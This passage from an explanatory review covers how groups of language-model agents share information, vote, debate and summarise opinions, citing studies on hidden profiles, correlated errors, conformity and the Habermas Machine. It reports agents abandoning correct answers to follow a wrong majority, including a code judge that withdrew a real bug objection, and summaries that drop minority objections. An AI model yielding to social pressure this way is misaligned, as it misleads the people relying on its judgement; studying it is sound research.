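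In the "exchange, then decide" procedure, each agent spends two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving one reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each then summarises the strongest evidence and what remains uncertain, and votes. The procedure does not tell agents that their facts differ, or require them to reveal everything. That makes it more practical than full disclosure in a group whose members know thousands of things, most of them irrelevant. Because the procedure combines several changes, the experiment does not show whether sharing facts or raising doubts made the difference.

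The gain is probably smaller than it looks in the table. In ordinary discussion, GPT-4.1 was right 3.7% of the time on these 18 tasks but about 34% of the time across all 65. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 17.3% on the 18 tasks and 55% across all 65. Either the 18 tasks were unusually hard or something else differed between the runs. Scores of 80% and 73% would still be substantial improvements over the higher starting scores.

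Telling agents to disagree was much less dependable. On the three original tasks, having one agent in four argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%.

Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, describe a system that directs a discussion between agents. Before each message, every agent reports a probability for each answer. A controller then chooses an instruction, such as testing the leading answer, explaining a disagreement or giving one new fact. It bases this choice on how uncertain and divided the agents are, whether the last message added evidence or only repeated it, and whether the group has become confident too soon. Requests for facts go to the agent that has spoken least, since it may still have information it hasn't shared. Requests to explain a disagreement go to the agent whose probabilities differ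 most from the group's average.

Across 12 models, a controller that followed fixed rules averaged 83% accuracy on HiddenBench, compared with 26% when agents took turns. DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 43% to 100%. The 83% average also exceeded the 70% that the models achieved with all the facts and no discussion. Babu and colleagues suggest that evidence may be easier to use when it arrives in stages than all at once.

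Part of the improvement may come from the wording of the prompts. The Consilience prompts label information that only one agent can see and include an instruction to share evidence relevant to the decision, while HiddenBench's usual prompts do neither. Removing any one type of instruction from the controller lowered accuracy by an average of less than five percentage points across controllers, so the controller's particular choices may matter less than the general encouragement to reveal facts. On a second set of tasks, which involved planning a group trip, the best controller reached 67%, compared with 50% for undirected discussion.

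Before choosing an instruction, Consilience tries out every available one and scores the discussion that would result. It also comes with a statistical guarantee that, in any given round, the controller's proposal will usually score almost as well as the best alternative. Babu and colleagues state that this does not guarantee a correct answer. Trying out every instruction requires generating several possible messages for each message the group keeps.

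### When the rare fact misleads

In HiddenBench, the shared facts are designed to mislead. When Imel and colleagues gave one model only the shared facts, it chose correctly 6% of the time, far less often than when it had no facts at all. With only the private facts, it chose correctly 91% of the time. Outside such tests, the facts everyone knows often support the right choice, so the 30% average on HiddenBench measures how groups perform when shared facts are misleading, not how often they go wrong in general.

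A group also should not always favour what only one member knows. Imel and colleagues wrote 60 decision tasks, each with five facts that supported the right option, three that supported a wrong one and four that were irrelevant. They varied which facts all the agents shared and which only one agent had. The agents stated all the facts, but the model that made the final decision saw only a limited selection. Choosing the rarest facts first had worked very well on HiddenBench. Across the new tasks, it did no better than choosing at random, because the misleading facts were sometimes the rare ones.

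A group can also give a fact too much weight because many agents state it. Each fact was labeled with the names of the agents who had stated it, and the deciding model gave more weight to facts with several names. But the agents all had those facts only because the researchers had given them to everyone, so the extra names were not independent confirmation. In the standard hidden profile, removing the labels raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's accuracy from 73% to 97%. When the widely shared facts were the useful ones, removing the labels lowered another model's accuracy by about 11 points. To judge a fact, a group needs to know how each member learned it as well as how many members can repeat it.

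## Whether groups of language models give up correct answers

The agents in HiddenBench failed mostly because they didn't share the facts that pointed to the right answer. Agents that all see the full question can also lose a right answer, if the agent that finds it then drops it or is outvoted. Most of the evidence for this comes from multi-agent debate, in which agents answer separately, then receive the question again with the others' answers, and often their reasoning, and revise. This may repeat for several rounds before a program counts the final answers and returns the most common one. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) also describes variants in which each agent sees only some of the others' answers, or a central agent reads them all and writes the next answer.

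The agents write their first answers before seeing anyone else's, so the cascades that Sunstein describes cannot begin until the second round. A program can also store every agent's first answer, so a debate leaves a better record than a committee meeting.

### Nine models, about two votes

Condorcet showed that a majority vote can be much more accurate than the individual voters if they err independently, but language models don't. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the one most of 100 people had given. The best model was right 71.8% of the time, and the majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been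 right about 94% of the time.

A formula from survey statistics turns this into a number of votes. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide, then

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

The average correlation here was 0.391, so the nine judges counted as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the number of independent judges they count as can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

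All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. On 51 pairs all nine were wrong, so no correct dissent could have been lost.

Using models from different developers did not solve the problem. The two models whose errors coincided most were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as three and a half independent ones, and that neither the model's family nor the style of the prompt explained the shared errors. Kohli estimates that panels of people would have had about twice as many effective votes as the models. That comparison favours people, because the correct answers were based on other people's opinions. But the models had just as few effective votes on a second test,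 in which the correct answers did not come from a poll.

### One model voting with itself

In the simplest vote, a program asks a single model the same question many times, lets the wording and reasoning vary, and returns the most common answer. This is usually called self-consistency (*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, 2026).

Condorcet's calculation applies here too, including when the right answer is in the minority. If a model gives the right answer on 40% of its tries and the same wrong answer on the other 60%, the most common of 101 answers is right only about 2% of the time. Voting therefore makes the model more reliable on questions it usually gets right, but nearly always discards a right answer that is less common than a particular wrong one. A right answer can win with much less than half the tries if the wrong answers are scattered, so the result depends heavily on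 whether the model keeps making the same mistake.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered small models' accuracy on most of the hard science problems it examined. Neither agreement among a few samples nor the model's uncertainty about each word identified these problems. Reasoning before answering may improve a model's accuracy, but it also makes the remaining mistakes more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched a reasoning mode on and off in otherwise identical models and collected 74,944 answers. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. Giving more weight to confident answers did not reliably beat counting all answers equally.

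A model may never produce a rare answer to an open-ended question. Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, grouped up to 64 answers to each prompt by meaning and returned the most typical answer in the largest group. This helped a lot in mathematics, but on requests for advice or explanation, nearly all the answers had the same meaning, so there were few distinct answers to choose from. A model of the same size that had not been trained to follow instructions gave more varied answers. Anyone trying to recover a correct minority answer from such a vote first has to check that the model produced one.

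### Whether debating improves on the vote

To find out what the discussion adds, Choi and colleagues counted the votes of five agents before any debate and compared the result with the vote afterwards. They averaged the results over seven tests, including arithmetic, medicine and everyday reasoning:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 72% | 62% |
| Five agents, vote without debate | 77% | 72% |
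| Five agents, best form of debate | 74% | 70% |

Voting accounts for all of the improvement over a single agent. For Qwen, debate did worse than the plain vote mainly because of arithmetic. The first vote was right on 99% of arithmetic questions, but accuracy fell to 76% after two rounds of debate in which all agents saw each other's answers, and to 67% after five. With arithmetic excluded, the vote and this form of debate both scored 73%.

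Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model that works like drawing balls from an urn. If each of five agents starts with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, it answers correctly 60% of the time. After each round, an agent adds one ball for every answer it has seen, including its own. On average three of the five answers are right, so the agent then has nine balls for the right answer and six for the wrong one, which is still 60%. In a particular debate, the first five answers may happen to include four right ones or only one, which shifts the agents' chances of answering correctly in later rounds. Over many debates, these gains and losses cancel out.

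The agents in this model count answers and ignore arguments. The model therefore cannot reproduce what happened in Trouche's groups, where one person with a good argument often persuaded everybody. Still, the average accuracy of the real agents barely changed from round to round, as the model predicts.

In one version, the researchers used the answer key to stop agents from changing right answers. After five rounds, accuracy was 83%, compared with 71% in ordinary debate. No real system can do this without already knowing the answers, and the rule also protects lucky guesses, but the 12-point gap gives a rough upper limit on how much accuracy these agents lost by abandoning right answers.

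*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) reports a very different result with logic puzzles. Each character in a puzzle is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies, or a spy who may do either. Agents, usually in teams of three, had to work out each character's role from the characters' statements, and discussed one character at a time. The average agent solved 35% of the four-character puzzles before the debate and 77% after it. With eight characters, the average rose from 23% to 45%.

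These puzzles are hard to solve but easy to check, and Laughlin's work on human groups suggests that discussion helps with such problems. The agents may also have done better just because they worked through each puzzle a second time, in smaller steps. None of the study's six controlled comparisons had agents do that alone, so the study does not show how much the other agents contributed.

### Agents facing a wrong majority

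Wu and colleagues also found that agents that started in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time. Agents that started in a wrong majority ended up right 34% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30% with GPT-5 mini, and less than 4% in one of the Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite teams. Agents in a minority were more likely to keep a right answer than to correct a wrong one, so correct minorities may often have lost because they failed to persuade the others rather than because they gave in. Teams rarely reversed a wrong majority, but these reversals had the strongest link with a team's final accuracy. That link is partly arithmetic, since a reversal turns a wrong team answer into a right one.

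Scripted opponents make it easier to measure how often an agent gives in. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, first had 23 models answer questions alone. They then repeated the questions that each model had got right, adding wrong answers that supposedly came from other models. The models switched to the wrong answer this often:

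| Other answers shown | General knowledge | Hard science | Recall of obscure facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong | 11% | 37% | 43% |
| A wrong majority and one right | 15% | 46% | 55% |
| Four wrong | 23% | 55% | 71% |

The first two columns are multiple-choice tests, in which some of the abandoned answers were lucky guesses. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at answers that a model had kept against a single opponent. Faced with four opponents, models gave up 15% of these answers in general knowledge and 34% in hard science. Larger models gave in as often as smaller ones, but on both multiple-choice tests more accurate models gave in less.

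As in Asch's experiments, a single correct ally helped, though less than it helped his students. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found that an ally's effect can depend on group labels. They told each of 12 models that it and the other participants belonged to groups, some as arbitrary as "Group Blue". When everyone else was in the model's own group and gave a wrong answer, the model followed them 16.7% of the time. The figure barely changed with a correct ally from that group (16.4%) and rose to 21.4% with one from the other group.

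Agents that never gave in could not learn from others. Hussain and Nielbo tested five prompts meant to make models decide more independently. When the group was wrong, the strongest published prompt made models keep 8 percentage points more of their right answers on general knowledge questions. But it also made them 15 points less likely to accept a right answer from the group when they were wrong themselves. Whether the prompt helps overall depends on how often each situation arises, and a unanimous group is usually right.

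Reasoning step by step before answering was the only prompt that improved both, by 7 and 10 points, but it did so only in subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer. Working out an answer gives an agent something to compare with the group's. For a date or a name, which an agent either remembers or doesn't, reasoning involved the same trade-off as the other prompts.

### Unanimity after one round

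In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) tested debate on computer code, where running a program shows whether it works. Seven models from seven developers first judged separately whether each of 600 short programs was correct. In each of three further rounds, every model saw the other six verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and judged again.

Shu dropped a program whenever a judge's reply contained no readable verdict, which left 291 programs with complete results. The judges were unanimous on 39.5% of these before the debate, 95.2% after one round and 99.3% after three. The majority's accuracy rose from 91.8% to 92.4%, a difference of two programs.

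At first, the majority of the seven judges was wrong about 24 programs, and all seven were wrong about eight of these. By the end, the majority was wrong about 22 programs, and all seven judges agreed on each of those wrong verdicts. So on at least 14 programs, at least one judge started with the right verdict and gave it up. One judge that had found a real bug withdrew its objection, writing, "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation."

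Most of the dissent that disappeared was mistaken, though. The first votes were split on about 176 programs, and the majority was right on 160 of them. The majority was wrong only slightly more often when the vote was split (9%) than when it was unanimous (7%). Across all 600 programs, however, the majority was wrong on 35% of the 4–3 votes, compared with about 15% of the rest. Programs with 4–3 votes were also much more likely to drop out of the study, so its main figures describe the easier cases.

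To find out why the judges converged, Shu repeated the first debate round on 280 programs with parts of it removed:

| What the judges saw before deciding again | Share of unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| First verdicts, for comparison | 43.2% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| No other verdicts, only a request to look again carefully | 83.6% |
| The others' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% |
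| The others' real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% |

Asking the model judges to look again produced 79.6% of the rise in unanimity that the full debate did. These judges had no information about the other verdicts, so they can't have been conforming. Perhaps a second look removes each model's individual mistakes but leaves the tendencies that the models share, which would also explain why accuracy barely changed.

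The other judges may have caused more than the remaining fifth of the rise. During a debate, a judge may follow the majority on a program where a second look alone would have changed its verdict, and the experiment can't separate the two causes. When judges changed their verdicts after seeing random ones, 89.5% of the changes were towards the random majority, which shows that the group does influence its members. Adding the real reasons to the real verdicts made a difference of only 4.3 percentage points, although longer arguments might have had more effect.

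The first separate verdicts are the ones to keep if a group wants to know where its members disagree, because even asking each model privately whether it is sure would remove most of the disagreement.

### What an agent that gives in still represents

Psychologists can interview a person who went along with a group. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) instead looked at the numbers a language model computes internally while it produces an answer. They used questions with an unstated middle step, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is?" To answer Madrid, the model has to identify the country as Spain, a word that appears nowhere in the conversation. After the model had answered correctly alone, three scripted agents all gave a wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again.

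How often models gave in varied enormously:

| Model | Gave in | Gave in when its first answer was hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% |

The last column comes from a version in which the transcript left out the model's own earlier answer. Seeing that answer made three of the models much less likely to change it, so whether an agent keeps its answer can depend on a small detail of how a developer sets up the debate.

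The researchers then used a technique that translates a model's internal numbers into the words it is disposed to produce. They checked how often the middle step, "Spain" in the example, was among the top 100 of more than 100,000 possible words, and how often an unrelated entity of the same kind was. In Qwen3.5-4B agents that had given in, the original middle step made the top 100 more often than the unrelated entity, by 85 percentage points. The difference was 24 points for Gemma, 22 for the larger Qwen model and only 3 for Llama. When the first answer was hidden, the difference was between 25 and 43 points in all four models, so it did not come only from rereading that answer.

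These agents were still working out the premise of the right answer while stating a different answer. Ni and Zou caution that this is not evidence of belief. Anyone who reads a question about the Sagrada Familia may think of Spain, whatever answer they then give. In the two Qwen models, artificially strengthening the original premise brought back the original answer in 41% of attempts for the smaller model and 19% for the larger, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated premise. This suggests that those models could still use the original premise. Strengthening it had no such effect in the other two models.

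A low reading is also weak evidence. When the researchers told agents which answer to report, without trying to persuade them, the middle step nearly vanished in three of the four models. The method therefore can't distinguish agents that complied from those that internalised the group's answer, in the psychologists' sense.

It also does not provide an easy way to recover lost answers. In free debates between copies of the same model, Ni and Zou took a vote based on these internal readings after the first round. For every model, this vote was no more accurate than a vote based on the agents' stated answers.

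### People and models on the same puzzle

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) compared models directly with people, using 100 online group discussions of the Wason card task. In this puzzle, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the group must decide which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "every card with a vowel has an even number on the back". The right choice is the vowels and the odd numbers, but most people pick something else. For each human participant, Shao set up an agent that started from that person's answer, and the agents then held their own discussion.

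Of the 45 human groups in which everybody spoke, 51.1% ended in full agreement. The corresponding agent groups, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did so 85.2% of the time in its ordinary chat mode and 95.6% in its reasoning mode. This is the fair comparison because a silent person whose recorded answer never changes makes a group look divided. Shao chose it after seeing the data, but a second way of allowing for silent members gave almost the same gap.

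Agreement was a poor guide to whether a group was right. Across all 100 groups, the results were:

| | All agreed on the right answer | All agreed on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 11% | 13% |
| Chat mode | 54% | 32% |
| Reasoning mode | 84% | 12% |
| Chat mode, disguised puzzle | 37% | 43% |
| Reasoning mode, disguised puzzle | 25% | 74% |

The disguised puzzle had the same logic but used words such as "maple" and "lantern" in place of letters and numbers. The reasoning mode therefore probably succeeded on the original partly because the puzzle had appeared in its training data. Someone who saw only the final answers would have seen about the same level of agreement within the groups on both versions.

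To measure how much of the agreement came from discussion, Shao hid the agents' messages from one another. In chat mode, full agreement fell from 87% to 31%, and agreement on a wrong answer fell from 32% to 5%. Unlike among the code judges, most of the agreement here depended on seeing the other agents' messages. In reasoning mode, the agents agreed 91% of the time without seeing one another's messages, always on the right answer. When they could see the messages, they always agreed, but 12% of the groups agreed on a wrong answer. This suggests that discussion led some groups away from a right answer that their members would have found alone. Shao did not hide the messages on the disguised puzzle, so the 74% may reflect a mistake that the agents would all have made separately.

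### Which models researchers have tested

Most of these experiments used small or inexpensive models. The main tests of the urn model used language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest model in *Silent Dissent* has 27 billion. The code judges included Claude Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-max. Some results suggest that better models would give up fewer correct answers. More accurate models gave in less on the multiple-choice tests, and Soffer and colleagues found that asking models to reason first cut how often they followed a wrong majority from 13.3% to 6.7%. But reasoning also makes wrong answers more alike, so a group of stronger models might start with fewer dissenters.

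Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested much stronger models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model chose a word to fill the gap in a sentence, first alone and then after reading that up to ten others had all chosen a different word. If the model sometimes chose that other word when alone, reading that ten others had chosen it made the model choose it 49 percentage points more often. The increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models almost never switched to a word that meant something quite different.

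Several words can fit such a gap, so a model can switch between near-synonyms without giving a worse answer. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether these models would abandon a proof or a correct diagnosis. It does suggest that they are most likely to adopt a wrong answer when it already seems plausible to them, as the dry weight of the soil did to Joan's neighbours.

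## Whether group statements and summaries written by models keep minority objections

After agents debate, a program can compare their final answer with their first ones. When a model writes a text on behalf of a group of people, readers usually have nothing to compare the text with, so if an objection is missing, they will probably assume that nobody made one.

Members who receive a group statement can at least refuse to endorse it. A summary of a public consultation goes to officials instead, and most of the people who contributed opinions never get to rate it.

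### Statements that a group will endorse

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write group statements. Participants in Britain formed groups of four or five, and each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to renationalise the railways. The model wrote 16 candidate statements based on these opinions. A reward model predicted how strongly each member would agree with each candidate, and the program showed the group the candidate with the highest average predicted agreement.

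This reward model, unlike those in ordinary preference training, used each member's own opinion to score statements, so the same statement could score high for one member and low for another.

Members rated the statements from 1 to 7. They had started on different sides of the question in about half of the rounds, and in 41% of those, everyone at least somewhat agreed with one of the model's statements.

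But people can endorse a statement that leaves out much of what they said. Bakker and colleagues give an example about speed limits, picked at random from the divisive questions with three opinions. One participant wanted lower limits because of pollution, fuel use, rubber particles from tyres and road deaths. Another was happy with the higher limits but wanted some of the lower limits in built-up areas reduced and better enforced. The third thought the limits were mainly fine. The model's statement was that the current limits are appropriate, and that there should be stricter enforcement and more education about how driving fast affects fuel use and pollution. It left out that two of the three participants wanted some limits lowered. It included the first participant's concerns about fuel use and pollution, but in support of education rather than lower limits.

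For some statements, the researchers secretly withheld one or two members' opinions from the model. Those members agreed with the resulting statement 0.47 points less than the others did on the seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. Bakker and colleagues conclude that the model uses the particular opinions it receives instead of writing something anyone would like. The similar quality ratings also suggest that a reader can't tell from the quality of a statement whether somebody's opinion is missing. The 0.47-point difference is an average over everyone left out, including people whose opinion another member had also expressed, so the difference might be larger for a lone objector.

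### The average, the vote and the worst-off member

Suppose a model drafts three statements for the roof committee:

- X: "We want to accept the contractor's offer."
- Y: "We value green space and want our building to be safe."
- Z: "We want to accept the offer if an engineer first confirms that the roof can bear the wet soil."

The members would rate them as follows:

| Statement | Each of the other four | Joan | Average | Lowest |
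|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 7 | 1 | 5.8 | 1 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Z | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |

If the model had written only X and Y, X would win both on average score and in a vote, by four to one. Y would win if the choice depended only on the least satisfied member's score. But Joan gives Y a 5 only because it contains nothing she could object to, so that rule is less kind to dissenters than it sounds. Residents who read Y would learn nothing about the soil. They would be better off with X and a note that one member disagreed.

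Z includes Joan's objection and has both the highest average score and the highest minimum score. But X beats Z four to one in a vote, because the other four slightly prefer a statement without a condition. A vote doesn't measure how little they mind the condition or how much Joan minds its absence. Z can't win under any rule if the model never writes it.

Bakker and colleagues used a family of rules that runs from the average to the worst-off member. For *n* members with scores *u*, the value of a statement is

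[(*u*₁^(1−α) + … + *u*ₙ^(1−α)) ÷ *n*]^(1/(1−α)).

When α is 0, this is the average. As α grows, low scores count for more, until only the lowest matters. At α = 1 the formula breaks down, and one multiplies the scores and takes the *n*th root instead. X then gets

(7 × 7 × 7 × 7 × 1)^(1/5) ≈ 4.7,

which is already less than the 5 that Y gets.

In Bakker and colleagues' experiments, however, whether the program used the average, the product or the worst-off member made no reliable difference to the average or the lowest rating. They suggest that the average already takes minority views into account, since statements selected this way also raised the lowest rating in a group. Another possible reason is that one model wrote all 16 candidates from the same opinions. If the candidates hardly differed on the disputed point, the program's choice would matter little.

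### The Habermas Machine, step by step

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) developed this approach into the Habermas Machine and tested it in experiments with 5,734 participants. An objection like Joan's could get lost at several points in the procedure.

Each member first writes an opinion in private. Members never talk to one another, which removes most of the pressure that Asch studied. According to a later paper by Tessler and colleagues on whether such systems can improve democracy, survey participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. But without discussion, Joan can't show the others her arithmetic, which people with the right answer could do in the experiments by Trouche and colleagues. The others see it only if it gets into a statement.

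A language model then drafts candidate statements, for instance 32 of them. The 2024 system prevented exact duplicates but did not ensure that the candidates covered the range of opinions in the group. If no candidate mentions wet soil, the objection is lost before anyone votes.

Next, a reward model predicts how each member would rank the candidates. A wrong prediction has the same effect as a misread ballot. Tessler and colleagues warn that such mistakes may be more common for people who struggle to put their views into words or who write in non-standard English. Using a general-purpose chatbot instead would not necessarily help, since a much larger general-purpose model predicted people's rankings less well than the small, rather old reward model the team had trained for the task.

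The program uses the predicted rankings to hold a simulated election and counts the votes by the Schulze method (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025, *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*). This method compares the statements two at a time, according to how many members rank one above the other. A statement that beats each of the others wins, and a further rule settles cases in which none does. Of the roof committee's three statements, X would win.

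Rankings have an advantage over average scores because, as Tessler and colleagues point out, averaging treats one person's 7 as equal to another's and gives more influence to people who exaggerate. But rankings also discard honest information about how strongly people feel, which may be the only thing in a lone objector's favour.

The real members rank the four leading candidates, and the same method picks a winner. Each member then writes a critique of the winning statement. This gives Joan a second chance, since she can point out that the statement ignores the soil. The system drafts new candidates from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner, and repeats the elections. Finally, the members choose between the first winner and the revised one. The whole procedure takes about 15 minutes per question.

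Participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by people playing mediator, and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. The preference was modest, at just over 56% of participants according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Statements revised after critiques won more approval than the initial ones.

### How much weight the minority received

Tessler and colleagues also checked whether the statements favoured the majority. They used embeddings, which are lists of numbers a language model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. From these they estimated where each opinion and statement lay between agreeing and disagreeing with the question. The minority had about as much weight as its share of the group in the first statements and more than its share in the revised ones, perhaps because dissenters had the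 most to criticise.

This is good evidence that the system did not simply write down the majority's position. But a single scale from agreement to disagreement can't show whether a dissenter's reason survived. Put agreement with the roof garden at +1 and disagreement at −1. Four members are at +1 and Joan is at −1, so a statement that gives her a fifth of the weight lies at

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.

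"We like the garden, although we have some reservations" might lie there, and so might "We like the garden, but an engineer must check the weight of the wet soil." The measure would score the two as equally fair to Joan, although only the second could prevent an accident.

Tessler and colleagues call the measure imperfect for a related reason: common ground is often a new idea that doesn't lie between the original opinions. An engineer's visit is one example, since it is neither for nor against the garden.

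They also say that the system's design prioritised fair weighting over judging the substance of opinions. The program did not check whether anyone was right. A fifth of the weight may be reasonable for Piet's wish to help neighbours in arrears, but it makes little sense for Joan's figure for the soil, because averaging it with the others' figures makes the roof look strong enough when it isn't.

The groups were less divided after using the system, and people often changed their minds. Tessler and colleagues tested whether a slant in the statements had pushed people's opinions one way, and found no statistical relationship. That rules out one worrying explanation for the convergence, as far as their measure can detect it. It does not show whether the people who moved had heard a better argument or had only learned what the rest of the group thought.

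All of this evidence comes from groups of up to five people. With thousands of people, Tessler and colleagues expect that a system selecting for endorsement might produce short, bland statements, like statement Y. They suggest combining statements in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, each table would produce a statement, and the system would combine the statements ten at a time until one remained.

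An objection that only one resident holds would then have to survive three rounds of drafting. If each round kept it half the time, it would reach the final statement one time in eight. If a hundred residents share an objection but sit at different tables, and each table's statement records only that "one member disagreed", nobody may notice that there were a hundred of them. Residents could, however, read the statements from every stage to find where an objection had disappeared, which they could not do with a single summary of a thousand opinions.

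### Agreement as the goal

Some critics think the Habermas Machine has the wrong aim, even if it weighs opinions fairly. Palomo Hernández objects that a session cannot end with the discovery that people's positions are irreconcilable, because a session without agreement counts as a failure. Participants only write twice and evaluate twice, always alone. He thinks deliberation should also let people reconsider what they want by exchanging reasons, whereas the machine takes their opinions as given and looks for the text that suits them best.

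He also thinks the designers misread Habermas, the philosopher they named it after. In a 2022 article, Habermas called consensus unattainable. He required people to be open to agreement when they enter a discussion, and he wanted its results to stay open to challenge. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports a similar argument by Volpe, that the prospect of consensus makes a discussion possible but is not its purpose.

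In *Computation and Deliberation*, on BLOG@CACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra notes that the 2024 study measured agreement and endorsement, but not whether participants came to trust, respect or understand one another. They may have found wording that everyone could accept while the underlying dispute remained. He also worries about the finding that participants considered the machine's statements less biased. People who think a text is neutral may examine it less critically, which would make the machine's omissions harder to catch than a human mediator's.

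Tessler and colleagues respond to some of this in their later paper. They accept that people who never meet may miss out on trust and empathy. They also use "common ground" in a looser sense, to mean things that people accept for the sake of a conversation without necessarily believing them. A group statement could therefore record agreement on one point and disagreement on another, which is close to the meta-consensus that Dryzek and Niemeyer proposed. Tessler and colleagues add that the statements are proposals that participants can reject, not binding decisions.

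The reply shows that the technology could record disagreement. Revel and Pénigaud also point out that one could ask the model to describe where people differ. But the experiments tested statements of the form "We believe…", so the results on minority weight apply only to those. We also do not know whether people would endorse a text that states their disagreements as readily as one that plays them down. If they would not, a system that selects for endorsement would tend to discard texts that state disagreements.

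A statement that recorded disagreement would largely meet Piet's complaint, but it would help Joan only if it included the figure for wet soil.

### Eighteen models summarise a thousand opinions

Dissenters in a large consultation have no election, real or simulated, in which to object to a draft summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduced DeliberationBank, a dataset for testing how well models write such summaries. For each of ten questions, 300 Americans wrote an opinion, and models summarised the opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then rated a summary, including on how well it represented their view. The researchers trained a small model to predict these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 language models.

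They looked at minorities on two of the questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI is changing people's lives, with 1,000 new opinions on each. They defined a minority in two ways, by asking participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States, and by using a program to find the tenth or so of opinions that least resembled the others with the same stance or on the same theme.

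By both definitions, the summaries represented the minority less well. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gaps were:

| Definition of a minority | Tariffs | How AI is changing lives |
|---|---|---|
| People who thought most others disagreed with them | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Opinions unlike the others | 0.03 | 0.04 |

When the researchers chose equally small subsets at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the size of the group can't explain the result.

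The gaps are larger than they look. The researchers spread the 0–1 scale over eight points to combine two kinds of rating, but a rater judging a single summary used only the range from 1 to 5. A gap of 0.08 is about 0.6 of a point on the raters' own scale, and 0.02 is less than 0.2. On most measures, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by between 0.05 and 0.1 on the 0–1 scale. So on tariffs, a person's belief that most people disagreed with them could matter about as much as which model wrote the summary.

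The participants who felt they were in the minority and those who held unusual opinions were mostly different people, with an overlap of less than 10%. One participant who felt in the minority had written that they weren't sure what tariffs would do and wanted more data, but many others had said the same. One unusual opinion was that tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race, and another came from someone who uses AI to help ferment kombucha. People with unusual opinions generally did not think they were in the minority.

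Neither definition quite matches a view held by fewer people than the leading one. People can misjudge what most others think, and someone who supports tariffs for an odd reason still supports them. The second definition comes closer to Joan's case because her reason sets her apart. But it also covers the kombucha, which a summary for policymakers can reasonably leave out. A summary has to omit most of what a thousand people wrote. The gap shows that unusual points are more likely to be omitted, but not whether it was reasonable to omit them.

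Some of the gap may also come from the model that did the scoring. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with individual people's judgements, which is moderate but much better than general-purpose models achieved. The scoring model had few examples of unusual opinions to learn from, so it may have given some of them low scores even when the summary covered them.

### Canada's consultation on AI

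In October 2025 the Canadian government held a 30-day public consultation on its AI strategy and received 64,600 responses to 26 questions. Law professor Michael Geist (2026) reports in *An Illusion of Consensus* that the government used models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to read the responses and identify common themes. The government said this cut the work from many months to weeks. Staff reviewed the results at several stages.

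Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, compared official summaries with the responses people had written on two topics, education and trust in AI. Each summary had six sentences. Mahajan used embeddings to measure how similar each response was in meaning to the closest summary sentence. As a baseline, he repeatedly drew six random responses and treated them as the summary.

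The official summaries had lower average similarity than the random responses, at 0.514 compared with 0.565 on education and 0.533 compared with 0.579 on trust. Style may explain part of this difference. Six members of the public probably sound more like other members of the public than a government report does, and Mahajan found that the way people expressed themselves affected their scores separately from their topic.

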